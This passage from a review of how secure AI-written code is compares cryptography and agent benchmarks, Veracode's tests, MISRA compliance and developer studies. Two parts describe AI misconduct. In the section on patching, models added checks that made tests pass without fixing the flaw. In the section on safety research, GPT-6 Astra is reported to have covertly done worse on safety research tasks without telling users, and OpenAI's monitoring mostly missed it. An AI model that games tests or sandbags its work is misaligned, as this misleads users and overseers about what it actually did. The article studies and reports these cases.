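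The main measure is the share of programs with at least one flaw from a list of 58 types. Manolov and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with ordinary coding benchmarks, which often count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes the tests. That makes sense for testing whether code works, because a developer can run the attempts and keep one that does, but a developer who can't tell secure code from insecure code can't pick the secure attempt.

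The rates ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small downloadable model, to 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 70.0%. These figures include the prompts that asked for something insecure, but excluding those changes little. Across all seven models, 74.2% of programs had a flaw with neutral prompts, 76.9% with insecure prompts and 71.7% with secure prompts. For GPT-5.1 Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, the insecure prompts gave the lowest rate of the three.

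The small effect of the secure prompts looks inconsistent with the 18.9 points that GPT-5.5 gained from a security instruction. The way flaws are counted may partly explain the difference. Manolov and colleagues found that the secure prompts often removed the flaw they named, such as a fixed initialization vector, but left another, such as missing authentication. A program that goes from two flaws to one is safer but still counts as flawed. This happens less often when a study checks for only 13 mistakes.

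CIPHER's longer list of faults probably also explains much of the gap between the two studies' overall rates. Lu and colleagues did not count authentication failures, the most common problem in CIPHER, so their rates probably understate the share of programs with a serious flaw. CIPHER's rates may overstate it, because its list also includes lesser faults, such as keeping a password in memory longer than necessary, and not everyone would reject a program for those.

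CIPHER's results are also less certain because another AI model did the grading. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each program several times, labelled any flaws and had to point to the lines responsible. Human experts then checked 210 programs, and the model's accuracy against their verdicts was 86%. It repeatedly marked hashing functions as flawed because they offered more algorithms than the prompt had requested. The experts checked 1.3% of all the programs. Manolov and colleagues report 9.33%, but that is 210 as a share of a single model's output. They warn that GPT-4o might share blind spots with the OpenAI models it grades.

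The researchers also did not measure whether the programs work. This makes the ranking of models hard to interpret, because a program that does less has fewer places for a flaw, which might be one reason a small model came out best. Even so, all seven models produced flawed cryptographic code in more than half of their answers to neutral prompts. A 14% grading error rate is too small to overturn this for most of them, although Qwen2.5 Coder, at 53.7%, is close to half.

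### Newer models and reasoning

OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by October 2026, and neither study tested it. Most evidence on recent models with reasoning switched on comes from general tests of code security. In Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models produced secure code in about 65% to 70% of tests, up from 50% to 60% for its earlier models. Veracode compared different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, so other changes in training could account for some of the gain. If reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's failures by the same proportion, its misuse rate would fall from 36.6% to roughly 26%. This is only a guess, but it suggests that the lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain all the misuse that Lu and colleagues found.

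Tests from late 2026 also suggest that models are improving but still often write insecure code. At the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 models ranked highest but that progress was slow. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which mainly covers flaws other than cryptographic misuse, the best of six coding agents at their highest reasoning setting produced working and secure code for only 25.1% of tasks.

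One large test from October 2026 does include a cryptographic check. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models the same tasks in several programming languages, without a security instruction. The newest models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning on. The researchers ran each program on ordinary inputs and then on an input designed to trigger the flaw, rather than searching the code for known patterns. They report what share of the programs that passed the functional tests were insecure. This is close to a misuse rate, except that it counts only programs that work, not all those that compile.

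In the signature-verification tasks, a program has to check a token, a small piece of signed data that might show who a user is. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The insecure programs that the researchers inspected checked the signature against the key but accepted any algorithm from the same family, when they should have required a specific one. The Python library does not decode a token unless the program names the algorithm, so almost every model named one.

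OpenAI's and Google's newer models did better on these tasks than their older ones. The downloadable models showed no comparable gain, although three of the five families used reasoning in every version tested, so reasoning alone doesn't seem to fix this mistake. The contrast between languages rests on very few tasks, because the benchmark has only one or two for some types of flaw. But the inspected code shows a clear cause, which is the reverse of Java's insecure ECB default. The misuse rate therefore depends on the library as well as the model. A library maintainer who makes the secure choice compulsory can prevent the mistake in code written by any model or person.

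## How often models get other security and safety code wrong

Most security code has little to do with cryptography, and checking it takes more than a short list of library rules. Researchers have tested models on everything from single unfinished functions to whole open-source projects, and have reported security scores from about 4% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from the design of the tests rather than the models.

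### Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested an early version of GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used AI assistant for programmers. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete securely or insecurely. They collected 1,689 completed programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model behind Copilot at the time predates ChatGPT. The 40% rate also doesn't apply to everyday programming, because Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a known type of flaw was likely. They did not test whether the programs worked. But later researchers kept the basic design, in which a model completes a short piece of code that can be finished securely or insecurely.

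### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode has given successive models a test of this kind since 2025. According to Veracode's description of the method, each task is a function with a comment that says what it should do. The model completes it once, and the prompt doesn't mention security. There are five tasks for each combination of language and flaw type:

4 languages × 4 flaw types × 5 tasks = 80 tasks

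The languages are Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. One of the four flaw types is the use of a weak cryptographic algorithm. The other three involve text that comes from a user. In SQL injection, the text can change a command that the program sends to its database. In cross-site scripting, a web page includes the text in a form that a browser can run as code. In log injection, the text reaches the program's log unfiltered, so a user can forge entries. Veracode uses its own static analysis scanner to determine whether each completed function is secure.

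Constantin (2026) reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the average pass rate started at 55% in 2025 and was 56% in July 2026. The best model in July was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 68%. At the end of October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had reached 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

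The results by flaw type changed much less. Vonk (2026) compared the July and October figures in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The table adds Veracode's spring figures and, in the last row, the unweighted average of the four flaw types.

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptographic algorithms | 86% | 87% | 87% |
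| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Average of the four flaw types | 49% | 49% | 50% |

The 87% for cryptography measures something narrower than the misuse rates in the previous section, which look much worse. This category covers only the choice of a broken or outdated algorithm, so a function that uses a sound algorithm with a key written into the code would pass.

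Veracode attributes the split between easy and hard flaws to the kind of reasoning needed to avoid them. A model can avoid SQL injection by copying a familiar safe pattern. To avoid log injection, it has to follow a user's text through the program and clean it at the right point, which people also find difficult. In spring, Veracode made the stronger claim that current language models lack the architecture for this kind of analysis.

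### Has the hard part really stayed flat?

Vonk noticed that Veracode's October figures are inconsistent. The headline figure of 62% matches the average of the 18 models on Veracode's leaderboard, but the four flaw types average only 50%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the flaw types differently. Unequal weights would not fit the published design, which gives each type 20 tasks. The same gap appears in the two earlier editions.

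In fact, under that design the headline and the breakdown can't describe the same models. Even with perfect scores on the two easy flaw types, October's average could be no higher than

(100 + 100 + 18 + 12.6) / 4 = 57.7%

The likeliest explanation is that the breakdown pools the newest models with many older ones. If so, it would barely move even when new models improve a great deal. A model with 73% overall must have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks taken together:

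(4 × 73 − 2 × 100) / 2 = 46%

That is about three times the rate in the breakdown. Unless Veracode has changed the mix of tasks, the best new models are much better at avoiding flaws that supposedly take too much reasoning for them to avoid. This is evidence against the claim that their architecture prevents them from avoiding these flaws, though a model that fails half of these tasks is still a poor substitute for a careful developer.

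The record of 73% is only one percentage point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%. The test has 80 tasks with one completion for each, so a one-point gap is about one task. OpenAI's best models have therefore hardly improved on this test since late 2025.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 49% in Veracode's October 2025 results, and a year later Opus 5.5 passed about 19 more of the 80 tasks. At least part of the rise in the average therefore comes from other companies catching up with the level OpenAI had already reached. The July and October averages are also hard to compare because the number of models grew from 11 to 18.

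Reasoning plausibly improves a model's score. GPT-5 scored 70% in October 2025, while GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, scored 52%. Size and specialisation matter less. In Veracode's July edition, models built for coding averaged 51% and general ones 52%, and large models scored only two points higher than small ones.

The programming language made a bigger difference than either. Java had a pass rate of 31% in October, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages. Veracode suspects that this is because models learned from the large amount of Java code in public repositories, much of which predates current security practice. Lu and colleagues' cryptographic tasks were all in Java, so the same models might have lower misuse rates in another language.

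### How far to trust the number

Half of Veracode's tasks test the two flaw types that most models fail, which lowers the average. Without log injection, October's plain average over the remaining types would be 63% instead of 50%, with the same models. The overall average is therefore more useful for tracking models over time than for estimating how much insecure code a developer will receive.

The scanner may undercount or overcount insecure functions. It looks for one flaw type per task, so a function can pass and still be insecure in another way. It may also flag a function for writing unfiltered text to a log when another part of a real program would already have cleaned that text. Veracode reports whether the code has valid syntax, but not whether it does what the comment described.

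Veracode also has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, and its July announcement recommends several of its own products. As Vonk points out, the October edition concludes that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one. This is a reason to want other evidence, but not to dismiss the results. Veracode did publish the improvement in October, and Pearce and colleagues, who were not selling a scanner, found a broadly similar rate of flaws in 2021.

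*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a similar average from a much wider test. The security consultancy IOActive, where Flood works, tested 27 models and applications on 730 prompts in 27 languages. None of the prompts mentioned security. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it was secure, one if its protection was incomplete and none if it was vulnerable. The average score was 58.9% of the available points.

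Flood's report is less convincing in its details. CodeGemma, a small downloadable model, scored 60.0%, slightly higher than the 59.5% scored by OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4. As in CIPHER, the score covers only security, which may favour models that write less. The report also gives a different average, 58.1%, in another place, and its figures for individual languages differ between sections.

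The most useful result is that models scored higher inside a coding agent than on their own. GPT-5.4 rose from 59.5% to 78.7% inside Codex, OpenAI's agent, and to 83.8% with added security instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. Tests of models alone may therefore understate how secure an agent's code is on short tasks. Agents have done much worse on larger tasks.

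### Agents on real projects

A typical solution in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* was about 20 lines long. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents add whole features to existing programs, to test something closer to vibe coding. They first released their benchmark, SusVibes, in December 2025.

They started from more than 20,000 changes that had fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software, and kept those from Python projects where the developers had added tests with the fix. For each change, they went back to the version just before the fix and used an AI agent to delete the vulnerable feature and write a request for it. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the security risk. The agent under test then has to write the feature again, and can run the program and revise its code as it works.

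Zhao and colleagues evaluated the result with two sets of tests, both originally written by the projects' developers. The functional tests check that the feature works, and the security tests come from the original fix. The researchers kept a task only if the old vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They also reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that required one particular implementation when another would be just as secure.

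The current version has 186 tasks and covers 79 CWE types. The average project has 236,000 lines of code and the average solution 175.

Zhao and colleagues tested three agents with four models each. The combination that solved the most tasks was SWE-agent, a research agent, with Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Among its working solutions, the insecure share was therefore

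1 − 11.8 / 57.0 = 79.3%

The other eleven combinations produced working and secure code for between 3.8% and 12.9% of the tasks.

One failure involved password checking in Django, a popular framework for building websites. A secure version does the same slow calculation whether or not the account has a usable password, but the agent's version returned immediately if the account had none. It accepted the right passwords and rejected the wrong ones, but its response time, which ordinary login tests don't measure, could reveal which usernames existed.

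A model's general coding ability is a poor guide to how secure its code is. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues compared four models only on tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved the fewest tasks overall, but it had the highest share of secure solutions on these shared tasks, at 30.4%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved far more tasks overall, but only 21.4% of its solutions to the shared tasks were secure.

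Every task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark comes from a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely, so the benchmark covers only places where mistakes are likely. They therefore go too far in concluding that people who accept any solution that passes the functional tests will leave a vulnerability in the program around 80% of the time. The figure applies only to features with a history of security mistakes. It also can't show whether agents do better or worse than people, because the original developers' first versions would all fail the security tests. On the other hand, the security tests check only for the historical flaw, so some of the solutions counted as secure may contain others.

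### What happened when the agents got a warning

The basic prompt already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues also tested two stronger warnings, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent received the full list of flaw types in the benchmark, picked those that seemed relevant to the task and then tried to avoid them when writing the code. In the second, the prompt named the flaw type that the security tests checked for.

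| Warning | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks the likely flaws | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Prompt names the actual flaw type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Naming the flaw type increased the number of secure solutions by only about six across 186 tasks. With one run per task, even that small gain is uncertain. Some insecure solutions became secure, but others that had been working and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused on security at the expense of other requirements.

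The agent was also bad at predicting which types of flaw a task was likely to produce. It picked an average of 7.2 types per task, when the true number was 1.1, and still often missed the right one. Yet letting it choose helped about as much as telling it the correct types, perhaps because looking for flaws made it reason about the particular program. The names of flaw types are fairly abstract, so an agent that knows to avoid "information exposure" still has to work out which information could leak and where.

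### Newer agents on the same benchmark

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer agents have done much better on an extended version of SusVibes run by Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has 200 tasks from 108 projects, and its prompts ask the agents to follow security best practices. In its results through the end of May 2026, the best combination of agent and model produced working and secure code for 24.0% of the tasks.

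In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 36.9% for Fable 5.1, which is about one task lower than Fable 5.1's earlier result. The table below shows results for successive models, each run in its own company's agent.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
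|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
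| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |

Security is improving. In Claude Code, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose sixfold between models released 16 months apart. Most of the early gains came from more solutions working. The insecure share of working code barely changed from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, then fell sharply with Opus 5. OpenAI's models stayed about the same for several versions, then improved with GPT-6 Astra.

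However, the risk has not fallen for developers who ship any code that works. Sonnet 4 produced working but insecure code for 39% of all the tasks, and Fable 5.1 did so for 50%, because many features that would once have failed now run. Compagna's colleague Haynes (2026) argues in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that the benchmark's hidden tests identify the secure solutions, but a developer without those tests has to read every solution.

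Memorisation makes the trend harder to interpret, because the projects are public and a newer model may have seen the actual fix during training. Some agents also found the fix on the web or in the project's history. Endor Labs runs automated checks for signs of either, has an AI model judge the suspicious cases and removes confirmed ones from the score. This lowered Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, but left GPT-6 Astra's unchanged. In an earlier review, Endor Labs found that copied fixes and scoring errors had inflated some of the first results. The published figures already include such corrections, but a remembered fix is hard to detect when the model rewrites it in its own way.

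Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In one task that no other combination solved securely, Fable 5.1 had to rebuild part of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original developers had left its error log open to anyone on the network. The agent read the existing code, noticed that files served in a certain way bypassed the login check, and put the log behind that check. Compagna found no sign that the agent had looked up the answer, and its code differed from the official fix.

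On a different set of tasks from Wu and colleagues, the best agent produced working and secure code a quarter of the time, which also suggests that current agents are still far from reliable. The tasks in both benchmarks were deliberately chosen to be difficult. The success rate for everyday features is probably higher, but these results don't show how much higher.

### Missing protections and incomplete repairs

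Sometimes an agent writes each part correctly but leaves out a protection that nobody asked for. In a small test, Amplifying gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 six requests for common parts of a web application, including login and admin controls. The requests didn't mention security. Neither agent added rate limiting, which caps how often somebody can try something such as a password, or security headers, which tell a browser to block certain kinds of attack. The test had only 12 sessions, too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows which protections users are likely to miss if they don't know to ask for them.

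Agents also write security code when they repair existing flaws. Hopes that AI will clean up old software depend on how well they do this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few repairs met this standard. The models often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the cause.

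In some trials, a validator program checked each attempt and the models could try again. This makes the second kind of failure more worrying, because an agent trying to pass a test can stop as soon as the test passes. Six hard cases are too few to predict how often agents would fail on routine repairs, but they do weaken the idea that companies can already leave the repair of serious flaws to an automated process.

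### Safety-critical software

Safety-critical software controls things that can injure people when it fails, such as brakes, medical devices and industrial machinery. An unusual sensor reading or an overflowing counter can make it fail without any attacker. As with security code, a program can work correctly in every ordinary test and still fail in a rare but important case.

Developers of such systems often follow MISRA, a set of coding rules that began in the car industry and restricts the features of C and C++ that programmers most easily get wrong. For example, C++ can silently convert a negative number to an unsigned type, which cannot hold negative values. If a program compares a temperature of −1 with an ordinary unsigned limit, the −1 typically becomes 4,294,967,295, and the program wrongly reports that the machine is overheating. Tests that use only positive temperatures would miss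 this error. MISRA forbids implicit conversions of this kind, so a checking tool can report the line even if nobody thinks to test a negative temperature.

Umer (2025) checked C++ code from five AI models against the MISRA rules and found that none produced fully compliant code. This is a strict test because a single violation is enough to fail, and a violation isn't necessarily dangerous. MISRA lets developers depart from many rules if they document a good reason. Compliant code can also be unsafe. For example, an infusion pump's software could follow every rule and still deliver the wrong dose, because the rules cover only how the code is written.

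Umer's result therefore shows that a manufacturer can't skip its usual checks on AI-written code, but not how often such code would cause harm. The benchmarks above add little, because SusVibes uses only Python and none of Veracode's four languages is common in brake controllers. Flood's memory tests are more relevant, since memory errors are a typical danger in C and C++. All the models did well on some of these tests, such as those for releasing the same memory twice, but only 20 of the 730 prompts concerned memory.

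A coding agent could probably remove many MISRA violations by running a checker and fixing the violations it reports. Establishing that a program handles every dangerous situation in the physical machine would be much harder, because that requires knowledge of the machine that may not be in the code.

### Weaker work on AI safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI described a model that apparently did worse than it could, whereas the tests so far treat a model's errors as limits of its ability. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* covers code for research into keeping AI systems safe. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks with two different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the description called the work AI capabilities research, and about 10% when it called the work safety research. The model did not tell the user that it was doing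 less.

The gap was related to the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, since safety researchers sometimes have to build the behaviour they want to prevent. Refusing would also have let the researchers give the work to someone else. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

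This means a model's score on one set of tasks may not predict how hard it will work on another. OpenAI could measure the difference because it compared matched tasks under two descriptions, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. The result doesn't show that models write worse encryption or login code when they recognise it as security work. OpenAI tested a particular kind of research, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap on the same comparison.

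## People with an assistant compared with people without one

Several teams have tested whether using an assistant leads people to write less secure code. In the best-known experiment, Perry and colleagues concluded that it does. Three other teams found no significant difference in security. The four teams' results differ less than these conclusions suggest.

### Five tasks with a 2022 assistant

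Two thirds of Perry's 47 participants were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professional programmers. Of the 47, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant that ran on a 2022 version of Codex (an OpenAI model, not the later coding agent of the same name), and the other 14 were the control group. Everyone had up to two hours, could search the web and knew that the problems concerned security.

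The tasks were to encrypt and decrypt text, sign a message, open a file only if it is in one permitted directory, add a record to a database with SQL, and turn a number into text in C. Two researchers graded whether each answer worked and whether it was secure. The table shows the share of secure answers, with the number of people in brackets.

| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
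|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% (7) | 43% (6) |
| Signing | 3% (1) | 21% (3) |
| Sandboxed directory | 12% (4) | 29% (4) |
| SQL | 36% (12) | 50% (7) |
| Number to text in C | 21% (7) | 14% (2) |

Some of the secure answers did not fully work. Among those that did work, secure or not, 23% of the assisted group's answers were secure, compared with 51% of the control group's. The assistant did not help people complete the task either, since 47% of the assisted group's answers fully worked, compared with 53% of the control group's.

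One participant asked the assistant for encryption code and received a function that used AES in EAX mode, a form of authenticated encryption. This mode produces a ciphertext and an authentication tag, which the recipient needs to detect changes. The assistant's function returned only the ciphertext. The participant concluded that the tag wasn't needed and submitted the code, so an attacker could alter messages unnoticed.

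Seventeen of the 33 assisted participants wrote encryption that the researchers graded as insecure, compared with two of the 14 in the control group, and some used ciphers that only substitute one letter for another. In the signing task, the most common mistake was using a library with unsafe randomness. The assistant gave one participant signing code that lacked an import statement. The participant worked out from the error messages which library to import, tested that the code signed messages correctly and submitted it, but the tests could not reveal the library's unsafe randomness.

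Perry and colleagues used screen recordings to trace each of the assisted group's mistakes to the assistant, the web, the participant or a combination of these. The assistant contributed to every type of security mistake at least as often as the participant did. This supports their explanation that the assistant caused the gap between the groups, although they acknowledge that attributing mistakes this way is partly subjective.

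### How strong that evidence is

With only 14 people in the control group, one person changes its result by seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues therefore used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a secure answer differ between the groups. It also adjusts for whether people had taken a security class, whether they were students and how long they had been programming. Across all five tasks, the assistant's coefficient was −0.63, with a standard error of 0.33:

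odds ratio = exp(−0.63) = 0.53

95% confidence interval = exp(−0.63 ± 1.96 × 0.33) = 0.28 to 1.02

The best estimate is that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 limit. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 5.6% of the time. The published model also has no term for the individual participant, although each person gave up to five answers. Ignoring that some answers come from the same person usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

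The separate tasks are weaker evidence still. Someone who runs five tests has five chances of a false alarm, so Perry and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a stricter limit:

limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / 5

No task showed a significant effect of the assistant after the correction. Encryption had the smallest p-value, 0.018, but its significance threshold was 0.01. Signing had the next smallest, 0.166, with a threshold of 0.02.

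The paper also reports simpler tests of single mistakes, some with p-values below 0.05. The signing result (p = 0.039) compares one secure answer in one group with three in the other, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07. For SQL, the text reports that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to injection (p = 0.041). The paper's results table gives 21% for the control group, which would make the p-value about 0.3.

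The abstract's claim that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code" is therefore too strong. The most likely explanation is still that the assistant made their code less secure, because the gap was large, was in the same direction on four tasks and fits the recordings. But the data are also consistent with a small effect.

### Confidence and trust

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. On every task, the assisted group gave higher average ratings than the control group, even though its answers were usually less secure. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was about 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. This difference is the basis for the worry about false confidence, but the control group's average comes from only two people. The pattern across all five tasks is better evidence, though Perry and colleagues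 report only averages for it and no significance test.

Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. In the directory task, those with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5 on average and those with insecure answers at 4.0. For signing, the figures were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one person in the group gave a secure answer. Participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's encryption suggestions, compared with 22% for the others. 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

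These findings don't establish that distrust makes code safer, because prior knowledge could explain both the distrust and the safer code. A person who already knows how to sign a message properly will distrust a bad suggestion and also write a better answer. If knowledge is the explanation, telling novices to be suspicious would help only those who could also find out what was wrong with a suggestion.

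### Two experiments in C

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that ran on a smaller Codex model. Three researchers spent a combined 66 hours reading the submissions together, without knowing who had used the assistant.

Their statistical question differed from Perry's. Instead of asking whether the groups differed, they tested whether the assistant made things worse by more than a set margin, as medical researchers do for side effects. If μ₁ is the assisted group's average rate of severe bugs per line and μ₀ the control group's, the test tries to rule out

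μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀

Sandoval and colleagues tested the claim that the bug rate with an assistant was at most 10% higher than without one. For all functions that compiled, the p-value was 0.04, which supports this claim. For functions that also passed the tests, it was 0.06, just above the significance threshold. Sandoval and colleagues consider bugs in code that passes its tests more worrying, because people are more likely to use that code. They also acknowledge that the choice of 10% is a value judgement.

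The direction of the difference depends on what one divides by. Per line of code, assisted students had fewer severe bugs, but they also wrote longer programs. Per function that compiled, they had 2.21 severe bugs and the control group had 2.09. The assisted group also completed far more functions:

control group: 139 functions × 2.09 = 290 severe bugs

assisted group: 204 functions × 2.21 = 451 severe bugs

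Two groups of equal size thus produced very different totals at nearly the same rate. This small experiment shows the effect of volume that Veracode warns about. Whether the higher total counts as harm depends on whether the extra functions were worth having.

Students in the assisted group wrote 63% of the group's bugs and 60% of its code themselves, so a line from the assistant was about as likely to contain a bug as a line from a student. Some errors did spread from the assistant. Of the 24 students whose code had one common memory error, 17 first got it from a suggestion.

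Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 participants, nearly all students, each solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the other was to process a file of transactions. The researchers told participants to write secure code, then scored each working solution from 0 to 100 based on how many flaw types it avoided from a list of possible ones.

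On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder transaction problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions remain just as secure. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because scores with and without Copilot didn't differ significantly on either problem (p = 0.44 and 0.36). Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

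The sign-in problem mostly tested memory handling and input checks, not access control. Of the 46 flaws in those solutions, 19 were memory leaks and only three concerned authentication or authorisation. Asare and colleagues' result on confidence differed from Perry's. On the transaction problem, people without Copilot felt less sure that their code was secure, and their scores were somewhat lower. Higher confidence with an assistant is therefore not always misplaced.

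### Freelancers with Gemini

Jost and colleagues ran the largest of the four experiments, with 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Gemini and 53 to use the paid version. They gave the developers two days to add registration, login and a personal list of links to a small Python web application, and instructed all of them to pay attention to security.

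Jost and colleagues scored only the 138 solutions that worked, on a scale from 0 to 5. A solution earned one point for storing passwords securely and one for avoiding each of four other flaws. The password point required a salted hash designed for passwords, such as Argon2. One of the other flaws was cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

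| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The test for any difference between the three groups gave p = 0.077. Comparing the paid version with no AI gave p = 0.025, or 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons, so Jost and colleagues report no significant difference. But the corrected value is about as close to the significance threshold as Perry's pooled result (p = 0.056), and it suggests benefit where Perry's suggests harm. Treating both results as suggestive is more consistent than taking Perry's as proof of harm and dismissing this one.

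The clearest sign of benefit is in password storage. Nineteen of the 47 solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 written with Gemini. Jost and colleagues don't report a test for this flaw alone. A chi-squared test on the counts gives p of about 0.006 if the two Gemini groups are combined, and about 0.02 if they are kept separate. Since this was the largest of five differences, the limit for significance should again be 0.01. The result meets that limit only if the groups are combined, and nobody decided in advance whether to combine them. It is still stronger evidence than the result of any single task in Perry's experiment.

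One developer reported that Gemini's first version of the registration and login code would have stored passwords as plain text. The developer, who already knew how to store passwords properly, noticed the problem.

### What experience explains

Programming experience had a significant effect in Jost's data. The published table gives an odds ratio of 1.23 per standard deviation of experience (about five years), while the text gives 1.43 in one place and the equivalent of 1.23 in another. Either way, the link is modest. The correlation between years of experience and security score is 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in scores.

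The table also gives an odds ratio of 1.54 for the paid version of Gemini compared with no AI. Going by the best estimates, using it helped more than five extra years of programming. The estimate for Gemini is less certain, which is why the effect of experience was statistically significant and the effect of Gemini was not. That difference in significance doesn't show that experience matters more. Experienced developers may also have differed in other ways that affect security, because Jost and colleagues could assign Gemini but not experience.

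Gemini seems to have helped people without security experience most, which is the opposite of what the harm view predicts. Their average score was 1.80 with no AI and 2.68 with the paid version. For people with security experience, the averages were 1.81 and 2.00. Each average comes from only about 20 or 30 people, so the pattern needs confirmation. The participants were also working developers who had been told to think about security, and people who can't program at all might fare differently.

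Gemini made little difference to developers' confidence. They rated the security of their own solutions at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. The average solution earned only about two out of five points, so all three groups were probably overconfident. Trust in Gemini to write secure code was moderate, at 4.20 for the free version and 4.06 for the paid one, and the difference was not significant.

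### Why the experiments disagree

Newer models make fewer security errors, which could explain why Perry's 2022 assistant seems to have done harm and Gemini seems to have helped. But model improvements can't explain why Sandoval and colleagues found so little harm, because their Codex model was weaker than Perry's.

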